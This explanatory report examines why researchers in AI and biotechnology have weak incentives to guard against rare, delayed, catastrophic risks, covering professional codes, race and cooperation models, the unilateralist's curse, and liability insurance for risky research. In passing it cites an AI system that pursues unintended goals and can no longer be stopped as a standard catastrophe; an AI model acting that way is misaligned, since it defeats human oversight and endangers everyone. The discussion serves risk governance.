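# Aligning researchers' incentives with responsible practice when the risk is rare, distant and catastrophic

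## What responsible research norms ask, and why rare catastrophes strain them

Suppose a researcher leads a project with good early results and two years of funding left. She comes to believe that the work has perhaps a one in a thousand chance of helping to bring about a disaster some decades from now. If she halts it, she would lose publications, possibly a promotion, and whatever good the research might have done. If she continues, almost certainly nothing will happen during her working life that anyone could hold against her. She therefore has little professional incentive to halt the project. In *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, an interview study of AI and biotechnology researchers, Nathan and Hyams (2022) note the general question of how to align individuals' incentives and motivations with responsible research. They argue that long-term,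 improbable and very large risks raise particular problems.

In this report, a catastrophic risk is an often small chance of harm on a global scale, up to human extinction. Two common examples in the literature are a pathogen that escapes after scientists have made it more transmissible, and an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and that people can no longer stop. Responsible research norms are shared expectations that researchers foresee, disclose and limit the harm their work could do, and stop or delay the work where necessary.

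### Where the norms come from

Researchers first meet these norms in professional codes. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018), a society for people who work in computing, requires its members to report any sign of risk that might result in harm, and to consider whistleblowing if their leaders do nothing. Members must take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning systems. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess it frequently or not deploy it. Biologists have the *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2021), which China and Pakistan submitted to a meeting of parties to the treaty against biological weapons. Under the guidelines, scientists should identify and manage potential risks and consider biosecurity at every stage of their work. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 academies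 of science, medicine and engineering, has endorsed the guidelines.

Under both documents, the researcher should think hard about the one-in-a-thousand risk and tell someone about it, but neither sets a probability at which she must stop. Their force is also limited because adopting the Tianjin guidelines is voluntary and the ACM can take remedial action only against its members, who join by choice.

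Funders also add conditions. The University of Reading's *Ethics and Responsible Research* warns staff that applications to UK Research and Innovation, Britain's national funding body, are scored for ethics and for their approach to responsible research. Part of that body, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), promotes a four-step routine: anticipate, reflect, engage and act. But EPSRC's *Research integrity in healthcare technologies* contains no fixed checklist and allows that detailed consideration may sometimes be "premature or even unwarranted".

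Such conditions draw on Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI), a mainly European policy framework that asks researchers to anticipate the social effects of their work and respond to them. *Developing a framework of responsible innovation*, by Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, set out four dimensions of RRI: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. Anticipation means exploring what the work might lead to, including unintended effects. Reflexivity means examining one's own purposes and assumptions. Inclusion means involving the public and others with a stake, and responsiveness means changing course in light of what is learned. The framework was developed partly alongside a British project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. The European Union later made RRI a theme throughout Horizon 2020, its research funding programme.

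In principle, anticipation and responsiveness cover the researcher's case exactly, but Nathan and Hyams argue that in practice RRI overlooks catastrophic risk, which institutions tend to treat as a security matter if they treat it at all. Genus and Stirling make a broader, related complaint in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. They warn that people working under RRI may spend their effort on how to carry out a line of research that someone has already chosen, and little on whether to choose it. RRI may therefore give little help to the researcher, who is deciding whether to continue at all.

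A moral argument also supports these norms without depending on any institution. Schummer (2020), in *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, starts from the ordinary duty to rescue a drowning stranger. That duty binds people who can see the danger and can do something useful about it without unreasonable sacrifice. It falls on scientists in particular because they can foresee some hazards that nobody else can. Schummer has in mind hazards that other people have created; a researcher's responsibility for her own project is more direct. The limit on sacrifice is harder to apply to rare disasters. It is reasonable to expect someone to get wet to save a life, but it is less clear how much of a career someone should give up to reduce the chance of a disaster by one in a thousand.

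### The dilemma of control

All of these norms presuppose that the researcher can foresee harm while there is still time to act on it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, doubted in 1980 that this was usually possible. In the Collingridge dilemma, as Genus and Stirling quote it, people can control a technology in its early stages but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so, and by the time the effects are plain, control has become "costly and slow". The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the early ignorance to the fact that the effects become evident only as people deploy the technology, scale it up and build it into economic and social life.

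Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a good example. Early refrigerators ran on gases that could burn, explode or poison the household. In the 1930s, as Schummer recounts, a team at General Motors under the chemist Thomas Midgley turned CFCs into an industrial product. CFCs were stable, non-toxic and non-flammable, so they seemed clearly safer. Output of the two main kinds rose from about 20,000 tonnes in 1945 to more than 800,000 in 1974. That year, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break up under ultraviolet light and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields life on land. By then, refrigeration, air conditioning, spray cans and foam manufacture all relied on CFCs. Japan and several West European countries, where companies had recently built new plants, objected to radical measures. In 1987, governments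 signed the Montreal Protocol, which set a schedule for phasing out CFCs. Current estimates put the recovery of the ozone layer near the end of this century.

That was fast by the standards of international politics, and Schummer doubts that anyone will match it soon. The case also shows that a risk can stay unknown at first partly because nobody has looked for it. Molina and Rowland needed four months and no new experiments, because other scientists had already published all the data. Someone could probably have warned of the danger some years sooner, though hardly in the 1930s.

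Collingridge advised keeping options open and preferring technologies whose errors people can find and correct. This is sensible for most technologies, but it leaves a gap for the worst catastrophes, because a mistake that ends in extinction leaves nobody to correct it. Preventing such a mistake then falls to people at the early stage, who know least about the consequences and have most to gain from going ahead.

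### Three features that cause trouble

*On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) divides the measures that might influence such people in AI into two groups, and the distinction applies equally well to other fields. Extrinsic measures are rules, rewards or penalties that lead researchers to act responsibly whether or not they want to. Intrinsic measures make them want to, for example by building a social norm, and Baum thinks these are at least as important. Extrinsic measures generally require some way to check compliance and punish breaches. The low probability, delay and scale of a catastrophe each make this harder, for different reasons.

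**Low probability.** Careless work almost always goes unpunished because it so rarely leads to disaster. Suppose the researcher runs forty projects in her career, each with an independent one in a thousand chance of contributing to a disaster. The chance that none of them does is about 96 percent, so she will very likely retire with a clean record and a sincere belief that the people who worried were wrong. Yet if a thousand researchers each run one such project, the chance that at least one contributes to a disaster is about 63 percent, even though almost all of them will see nothing go wrong and conclude that the work is safe. Funders can't wait for accidents to tell them which laboratories are careful, either. A laboratory that halved its risk, from one in a thousand to one in two thousand, would look the same as its neighbour for many lifetimes.

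**Delay.** The harm arrives after the grant has ended and the researcher has been promoted, and often after the researcher has changed jobs or died. Midgley died in 1944, thirty years before Molina and Rowland published their prediction that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would deplete the ozone layer. A penalty devised in 1974 could not have changed what he did, and no one in the 1930s had a reason to threaten one. Delay also makes it harder to decide who is responsible. A Belgian chemist, Frederic Swarts, first made CFCs in the 1890s out of scientific interest and patented nothing. Midgley's team made them commercial, other firms produced them in bulk, and millions of people used them in spray cans. After several decades, a disaster may have hundreds of contributors, each of whom can blame another.

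**Scale.** An externality is a harm or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides, and catastrophic risk is an extreme case. A one in a thousand chance of a disaster that kills ten million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths. If everyone alive were equally exposed, the researcher's own added risk of dying would be about one in 800,000, which is easy to ignore when a promotion is at stake. The usual remedy for a harmful externality is to make whoever causes it pay. Even at a million dollars a death, ten million deaths would come to $10 trillion, far more than any scientist, university or insurer could pay, and after an extinction nobody would be left to receive the money.

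A risk can have some of these properties without being rare, distant and catastrophic all at once. The damage from CFCs was delayed and enormous, but it was not improbable given the quantities being produced. An escape from gain-of-function research (experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly) would be rare and possibly catastrophic, but it could follow within days. When a risk has all three properties, the difficulties multiply because one property gets in the way of the obvious remedy for another. An authority that seldom catches offenders can normally compensate with a heavier penalty, but here the heaviest penalty anyone could bear is tiny next to the harm, and the offender might be dead before it could be imposed.

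### How ordinary research ethics differs

Universities and journals enforce many rules on scientists. The codes already mentioned also cover honesty about data and the protection of the people researchers study. When a scientist enrols patients without their consent, those patients can complain, and a signed form either exists or does not. When a scientist invents results, a colleague can ask for the raw data or try to repeat the experiment, and the paper has names on it. Plenty of fraud escapes notice for years, but these breaches are more often visible than a careless gamble with a remote catastrophe, and an investigator can trace them to a person. The act itself also breaks the rule, so a university can dismiss someone for fabricating data without waiting for anybody to come to harm.

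Existing norms and institutions offer plenty of guidance on familiar kinds of problems, as one of the ACM's fictional teaching cases shows. Quinn, a medical researcher, has built a tool that links anonymised genetic results, clinical diagnoses and social media posts, and now wants to publish its source code. An outsider might use the tool to identify the patients. In its analysis, the ACM can name the people at risk, the promises the team made to them and the ethics board that Quinn should consult, though the board may lack the technical knowledge to judge the danger.

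The researcher with the one-in-a-thousand project has much less to guide her. Her project puts everyone at risk, including people not yet born, and none of them has consented. If she carried on, she would be going against a judgement about probability, and competent colleagues may honestly disagree with that judgement. Rules can still cover what she does before any harm occurs, such as skipping a containment step or keeping quiet about a known danger. But then someone has to decide in advance which steps matter, and the Collingridge dilemma makes that hard.

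### Disputes over the description

Some AI researchers reject outright the words "low-probability" and "long-term" for the danger from AI, because they think a catastrophe is fairly likely and could come within years. The older view had some support when Nathan and Hyams wrote. They cited a 2018 survey in which the median expert expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2061. If the researchers who reject that view are right, the risk is less rare and less distant. Carelessness would no longer go unpunished almost every time, and the people responsible would still be in their jobs, or at least alive, when the harm came. But the scale of the harm would be the same, so a company or researcher would still keep the gains and share the loss with the whole world.

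Other researchers make the opposite objection, that the catastrophe is too speculative to base governance on. A senior AI researcher told Nathan and Hyams that only a "small minority" took the arguments about misaligned AI seriously. Even *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe, traces the field's beginnings to "pure speculation". The objection has some weight. Nobody measured the one-in-a-thousand figure in the researcher's case, and if an imagined disaster with a guessed probability were enough to halt a project, few projects would survive. Schummer concedes a similar point, that the search for possible hazards has no natural end, so scientists have to begin where they suspect the greater harms.

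The ozone case suggests how much evidence is enough to justify precautions. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a global loss of ozone. Regulators had a proposed chain of chemical steps, and other scientists could test each step and had confirmed several. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how far the arguments about AI or engineered pathogens meet that standard.

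Six kinds of evidence bear on what would change the researcher's decision. Economists can use theory to work out which rewards and penalties would move a self-interested person, but not how closely real scientists resemble one. Psychologists and economists can run experiments on how people respond to losses that are rare, delayed or shared, though never with a real catastrophe at stake. In interviews and surveys, researchers give reasons that may not be the ones they act on. Case histories from biology cover real decisions by people with careers to lose, but there are few of them, and no one can rerun them with different incentives. Records of formal requirements from funders, journals and conferences show whether researchers complied and what they wrote, but much less about whether the work became safer, because disasters are too rare to measure safety by counting them. The conduct of researchers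 at AI companies shows what some people will give up for the sake of caution, but outsiders hear mainly about those who resign or protest and seldom about those who stay and argue.

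## Theory: one researcher's choice, alone and among rivals

A person can care about humanity's survival and still rationally risk it. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives examples in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). In one, someone must either deploy the largest AI model to date or try to call the project off. They believe that models above some unknown size threaten human survival, and that there is a 1 percent chance this model is that large. Calling the project off would badly damage their career. They value humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as their career. Removing a 1 percent risk to that future is therefore worth less to them than a tenth of their career, so deploying is the better choice by their values.

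Grace adds that holding back prevents little if others would take the same step anyway, and that in many scenarios the disaster would come decades after the decision.

### A rule for holding back

Grace gives no formula, but the argument implies one. Judged by her own values, a researcher should hold back if

p × w × (1 − q) × d > c

Here p is the chance that the step leads to a catastrophe, and w is how bad the catastrophe would be for her, measured in careers. The chance that someone else takes the step anyway is q, so 1 − q is the chance that her restraint makes a difference. The discount factor for harm that arrives late is d, and c is her loss from holding back, also measured in careers.

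Suppose p = 1 percent, w = 10 (the upper limit in Grace's example), q = 90 percent, c = 0.5 (half a career) and d = 0.4 (roughly the effect of a 3 percent annual discount over thirty years). The left side is then 0.01 × 10 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.004. Her loss from holding back, c, is 125 times as large, so she goes ahead. She would hold back only if w exceeded 1,250.

That weight is less extreme than it sounds, because about eight billion people are alive. A weight of 1,250 means valuing one's career as highly as the lives of 6.4 million strangers. Someone who would give up a career to save one million strangers, and who counted every further million equally, would have a weight of 8,000 even without considering future generations. People who try to give everyone's interests equal weight, and some who have made preventing extinction their life's work, may well pass the threshold. Grace doubts that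 most people do. They rarely send much of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it, and many say that humanity's long-run existence does not matter to them for its own sake.

Because the terms multiply, changing one of them can move the threshold a long way. If nobody else could take the step, w would have to exceed only 125. If the harm would also come at once, the threshold would fall to 50. Raising the chance of catastrophe from 1 percent to 10 percent as well would lower it to 5. So it matters a great deal whether the AI researchers who expect a catastrophe soon, and think it fairly likely, are right. For a project with a one in a thousand chance of disaster and the other original values, the threshold is 12,500.

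The result depends heavily on q, and staff at AI companies appeal to it when they explain their own choices. Using q this way assumes that a replacement would take the same step, at the same time and with the same danger. If a refusal delays the work by two years or leaves it to a more careful team, it achieves more than 1 − q implies. The term also does not apply where risks add up. When a thousand laboratories each handle their own dangerous pathogen, one laboratory cannot justify its risk by pointing to the others, because each adds to the total. Finally, q depends on what researchers believe about each other. If ten teams each expect another to go ahead, all ten may go ahead, even if each would have stopped had it been alone.

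### When the researcher shares the danger

Some researchers, including one in an interview, reply that they would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else and so already have enough reason to be careful. The rule already accounts for this, since w includes the researcher's own death. Suppose she values the rest of humanity at ten careers and her own life at five. Then w is 15, still far below 1,250. Adding five relatives whom she values as much as herself raises it only to 40.

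Competition can remove even this small effect. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who each choose when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work that humans can. The winner takes nearly everything, and a misaligned system ruins both players whoever deployed it. A player deciding whether to wait knows that ruin may follow whichever of them deploys. The harm from ruin is the same in both cases, so it cancels out of the comparison, however large it is. In the decision rule, q is 1 and the left side is zero for every value of w. Players therefore deploy even at an expected loss under a range of conditions that Tan calls the "suicide region". This region widens as ruin gets worse, because the expected payoff from racing falls while the players' reasons for racing stay the same.

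Tan also reports a contrary result from a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan explains the difference by noting that their players have not yet begun to race, while the players in Tan's own model are already racing and each assumes that the other will accelerate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges that assumption, arguing that racing itself makes opponents more likely to race. Shared danger can therefore restrain a researcher only when she thinks her rivals might stop if she did.

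### Why clean records reveal so little

If the danger itself does not provide enough incentive, a funder could try rewarding laboratories that avoid accidents. Suppose a careful laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 2 in 1,000 chance. The careful laboratory has a 98 percent chance of going 20 years without an accident, and the careless one has a 96 percent chance. A funder who at first thought a laboratory equally likely to be either kind would, after 20 years without an accident, put the chance that it is careful at 50.5 percent. To be 90 percent sure, the funder would need to see about 2,200 years without an accident.

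A bonus for a clean record therefore gives laboratories very little reason to take care. Being careful raises a laboratory's chance of receiving the bonus by about 2 percentage points, so the laboratory would gain from taking precautions only if the bonus were more than 50 times their cost. Careless laboratories would collect almost as many bonuses as careful ones. Punishing the rare accident does not solve the problem either, because many institutions are judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to pay for the harm.

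This arithmetic assumes that the funder can observe only serious accidents. Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are more frequent, so the funder can learn more from them. But the funder usually hears about them from the laboratory's staff, and a bonus for a clean record gives the staff a reason not to report them.

### Measured output and unmeasured care

Most research employers reward publications, grants and working products rather than safety records, which are harder to count. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why such rewards can make people less careful, even when nobody intends it. In one of their examples, a factory worker earns a fixed sum for each item and also has to look after a shared machine. The more the employer pays per item, the more the worker neglects the machine.

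Their central result concerns a building contractor with two tasks. One, such as attention to detail, is valuable but impossible to measure, and the other, such as finishing on time, is measurable. Under a fixed wage, the contractor will do a moderate amount of work and, not minding how it is divided, will split it as the customer asks. If the customer adds any bonus for punctuality, however small, an hour spent on punctuality earns more than an hour spent on detail, so all the effort goes to punctuality. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the customer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

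The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the tasks compete for the same time. Where care and output support each other, as when good laboratory records help with both, rewarding output can also increase care. The second is that people will do some unmeasured work without extra pay. A fixed salary gives researchers room to act on the conscientiousness they already have, but it doesn't make them more conscientious.

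Evidence from ordinary business fits the theory. Holmström and Milgrom cite studies of electronics firms, which tended to employ their own salespeople instead of using independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. In fast-food chains, managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no incentive pay, while franchisees, who owned the long-term value of their restaurants, kept at least 90 percent of any extra sales. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) described moving from models focused narrowly on pay for performance to models that included employees with several tasks and firms that rely heavily on tools other than money.

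For research, the theory suggests weaker rewards for output wherever nobody can measure care. A university can do only part of this, because journals, prize committees and other employers also reward its staff for results. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing jobs so that one person does the measurable tasks and another does the rest. A biosafety officer on a fixed salary has no reason to hurry an experiment. But this works only for care that someone other than the researcher can provide. An officer can inspect the air filters, but the researcher who wants to publish usually chooses which experiment to run.

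### A race between teams

In the decision rule, other researchers appear only as a fixed number, q. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats them as players who respond to one another. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

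A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, improves its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, instead of losing to an equally safe rival, is worth s × e, so the cut brings an expected gain of εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds danger, at a cost of ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

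s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, safety settles at one half and the race ends in disaster half the time. More teams or more enmity make the race more dangerous. A higher μ makes it safer, because skill then counts for more and cutting corners for less.

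Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. When each team knows its own capability, the weaker teams cut the most, because they need the most help. When every team knows every capability, the leader can afford to be safe only if it is well ahead, and a close rival forces it to cut. These are the chances of disaster that their formulas give in three cases:

| Case | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know all |
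|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every case, the teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know where it stands cannot limit its corner-cutting to the situations where it would help most. The last row is an exception to the broader claim that more information is worse. When enmity is low and skill counts for little, it is safer for the teams to know every team's capability than for each to know only its own.

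The finding depends on teams choosing their level of safety once and at the same time, so that none can respond to a rival's choice. It also depends on a disaster never being worse for a team than the victory of a rival it hates. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a two-player model in which self-interest alone can favour a moratorium if a disaster would harm a country more than a safe victory would benefit it.

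### When rivals can watch and respond

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what would make such a pause possible.

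In one model, two firms each profit from advancing a technology and lose when the other advances, while progress at the frontier could ruin both. A firm that stops cannot start again. At some level of technology, a firm would stop if its rival stood still, because the extra danger would outweigh the extra profit. If the firms observe each other perfectly, neither goes beyond that level, since each knows that the other would see it stop and stop too. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, the firms may never stop, in which case disaster eventually becomes certain.

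Trust matters as well as observation. Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms, each of which would stop at once if the other did but suspects that the other may be one that never stops. They always race to disaster when trust is low, while two rational firms almost never race forever when it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, either outcome is possible, and faster detection can at first make things worse, because a firm that will soon learn that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

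This does not contradict Armstrong and colleagues, because the kind of information differs. In their model, a team learns how strong its rivals are and then makes a single choice, whereas here a firm learns that its rival has stopped and can respond. A laboratory may alarm a close competitor by publishing its latest test scores, but letting outsiders confirm that it has halted a project gives the competitor a reason to halt too.

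In a later model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the two firms can speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger arises only when the leading firm gets ahead of it. When the danger is high, the firms hold back enough for safety to keep up. When it is middling, they may either hold back or race, and when it is low they race, which is discouraging for rare catastrophes. But the firms count only their own lost profits, and would find restraint easier if they gave weight to the harm done to everyone else. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

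People may not weigh risks as carefully as the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but raised that player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. Neither raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent nor participants' attitudes to risk made a significant difference to how often they chose the unsafe option. In an unplanned further analysis, participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. The setback affected only the player who took the risk, so participants would presumably have given even less weight to a shared and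 distant loss.

### The unilateralist's curse

The race models all assume that the players know how dangerous the technology is. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, drop this assumption and assume instead that the players are unselfish. Suppose that five laboratories could each take a step that would do more harm than good, and that each wants only what is best for everyone. Each has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly judging the step to be safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 67 percent. With N laboratories and an error rate of p, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches certainty as N grows.

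The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. The winner of an auction may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less (Armstrong 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*). Similarly, the most optimistic laboratory decides for all the others. In 1859, for example, the landowner Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia because he thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

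So making researchers care more, by raising w, does little if the one who acts believes that p is close to zero. The curse can also make q high. Suppose a researcher correctly judges a step to be harmful and refuses to take it, but ten other laboratories could take it, each with a 20 percent chance of misjudging it. The chance that at least one will take it is 89 percent, even though all ten mean well.

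The 67 percent figure depends on independent errors. If all five laboratories read the same misleading paper and made the same mistake, the chance of someone going ahead would be 20 percent. The figure also assumes that each laboratory can act alone, and that each acts on its own opinion without considering what the others' inaction implies. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay, stresses the last condition, arguing that agents who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. Bostrom and colleagues agree that ideally rational agents would escape the curse, but doubt that people can do the calculation.

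They propose some simpler remedies. Laboratories can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, though this may be unwise when the information itself is dangerous. Each laboratory can require a larger expected benefit before acting, and raise that requirement as the number of laboratories grows. Or the laboratories can accept a group decision, such as a majority vote. In the example of the five laboratories, a majority vote would approve the harmful step only if at least three made the mistake, which would happen about 6 percent of the time.

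A rule of deferring to the majority could also have prevented much progress. Many advances came from people whose contemporaries disapproved, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action in general. Bostrom and colleagues raise the same objection. They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than those who did damage, and that in earlier times too much deference may have offset the curse. Scientists now win honours for being original and for being first, so they may no longer defer enough to offset it. Deference is also easier to justify when the risk is an irreversible catastrophe, because a good idea blocked by a vote can usually be reconsidered later.

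The curse can also work against caution. If a pause requires everyone's agreement, the one laboratory that most underestimates the danger can block it.

### Conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask when competing companies would choose to invest in safety on the understanding that others will do the same. All three were at OpenAI when they wrote the paper. They expect cooperation to be more likely when:

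- companies trust each other to cooperate
- all gain a lot if everyone cooperates
- a company loses little if it cooperates and its rival does not
- a company gains little by exploiting a rival that cooperates
- all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

An example with invented numbers shows how these interact. Suppose that two companies each get 8 if both are careful and 2 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the careless one gets 10. Each company then gets 2 more by being careless, whatever its rival does, so trust makes no difference. Now suppose that a fine reduces the 10 to 7. Being careful becomes the better choice for a company that is more than two-thirds sure its rival will be careful too. If the careful company is also guaranteed 1 when its rival is careless, it needs to be only more than half sure.

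A rare catastrophe weakens the last of the five conditions. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100 for each company on this scale, but mutual carelessness causes one only one time in a thousand, the expected loss is 0.1. That is too little to change anyone's choice, so getting companies to be careful depends more on the other four conditions.

Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they accept it may not. They also assume that companies can tell whether a rival is cooperating, which can be unclear in practice. Dealing with the same rivals repeatedly should encourage cooperation, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation, but very fast progress could leave too little time for that. Askell and colleagues point out that drug companies also profit from speed without abandoning safety, and think this is most likely because regulation,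 lawsuits and customers make unsafe products expensive. Voluntary schemes have a mixed record. Askell and colleagues note that the American nuclear industry's own inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties.

A more recent model suggests that one company can achieve little alone. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies three AI laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and would all lose everything in a catastrophe. Each considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates. They race through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with about a 4 percent chance of catastrophe.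 If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way, and much of the benefit is lost.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's illustrative scenario, so the results are not forecasts. Below a risk of about 12 percent, the model cannot reproduce the assumed speed of the race, so its figures are a poor guide to a 1 percent risk. The reasoning about incentives applies more widely. If every laboratory published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research, so in the model they slow to the pace of the common rule. Real laboratories publish late and keep some work private. Safety audits do not have the same effect as immediate publication, because a laboratory that passes one still gains as much as before from going faster. Gan therefore expects no slowdown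 from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 under which six companies accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on speed.

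## Proposals to charge research for the risk it creates

Laboratories like those in Gan's model might take the danger they create for others into account if they were charged for it. In the decision rule, such a charge lowers c, the researcher's loss from holding back, and a large enough charge makes holding back the better choice. Courts already impose a similar charge when they order people to pay for accidents, but hardly anyone could pay for a catastrophe.

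### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a laboratory with $1 billion in assets has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. But the victims could recover at most $1 billion, so the laboratory's expected liability is only $100,000 a year. A precaution that costs $5 million a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $50 million a year, but it would reduce the laboratory's expected liability by only $50,000. The laboratory has no financial reason to care whether the disaster would cost $1 trillion or $10 trillion, since it would lose the same $1 billion.

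Such a laboratory is judgment-proof. The economist Steven Shavell analysed how this affects incentives in a 1986 article, and Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites strong evidence of the effect from studies of environmental damage, including one of oil and gas drilling. Trout adds the complication that having few assets also makes care slightly cheaper, because a firm that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on precautions anyway. But when the chance of bankruptcy is 1 in 10,000, the saving is a hundredth of a cent on each dollar.

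Insurance can restore the missing incentive. An insurer that had to pay the full $1 trillion would charge at least $100 million a year, and if it charged safer laboratories less, the $5 million precaution would cut a laboratory's premium by $50 million. But no judgment-proof laboratory would choose to pay $100 million to avoid an expected bill of $100,000, so the law would have to require insurance.

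### Adding expected harm to the price of a grant

In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (2017), Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie proposed that funders count a project's expected harm as part of its cost. If two projects each need $1 million and one also carries $4 million of expected harm, reviewers would treat that one as a $5 million project and fund it only if its expected benefits were far greater than the other's.

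The proposal grew out of the dispute over gain-of-function research on influenza, for which the US government had paused new funding. The government commissioned a study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which quantified the risk of accidents but described the benefits only in words. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that reviewers should not try to weigh the risk directly against the benefits. Reviewers already compare uncertain scientific merit with a project's budget, and they can keep doing so if the budget includes a charge for the risk.

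Under this scheme, scientists would still judge the science, and specialists would judge the risk, which few grant reviewers know much about. The public would influence how much weight harm receives, through either the laws and courts that determine damages or an elected government that sets the charge. The people choosing the research would have to consider its full cost, but dangerous work could still go ahead if it was valuable enough, which a ban on particular techniques would not allow.

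The charge would also shrink research budgets, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest that governments increase them to compensate. They argue that the public already bears this cost through large, unpredictable bills to disaster agencies that had no say in the research. In 2007, for example, foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright in England because of badly maintained drains. Prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party was negligent. Governments paid for the compulsory slaughter of livestock, farmers lost business, and shoppers paid more for food.

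### Compulsory insurance

One way to set the price is to make laboratories buy liability insurance as part of each grant. Legislators would first impose strict liability, a duty to pay for harm even without negligence, which would have removed the obstacle in the Pirbright case. Many universities currently insure themselves. *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) points out that these universities' financial planners may therefore never consider the risks of a particular experiment. An outside insurer would have to consider them, because it would lose money if it charged too little.

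Farquhar and colleagues compare their scheme to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made private nuclear power insurable in the United States. Insurers had refused to cover reactors because the worst losses were too large and the risk was hard to model for such a small market. The Act made operators strictly liable and required them to buy as much insurance as the market could offer, and the government agreed to cover losses above that. Insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which, according to Trout, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge to the premiums of those that do badly.

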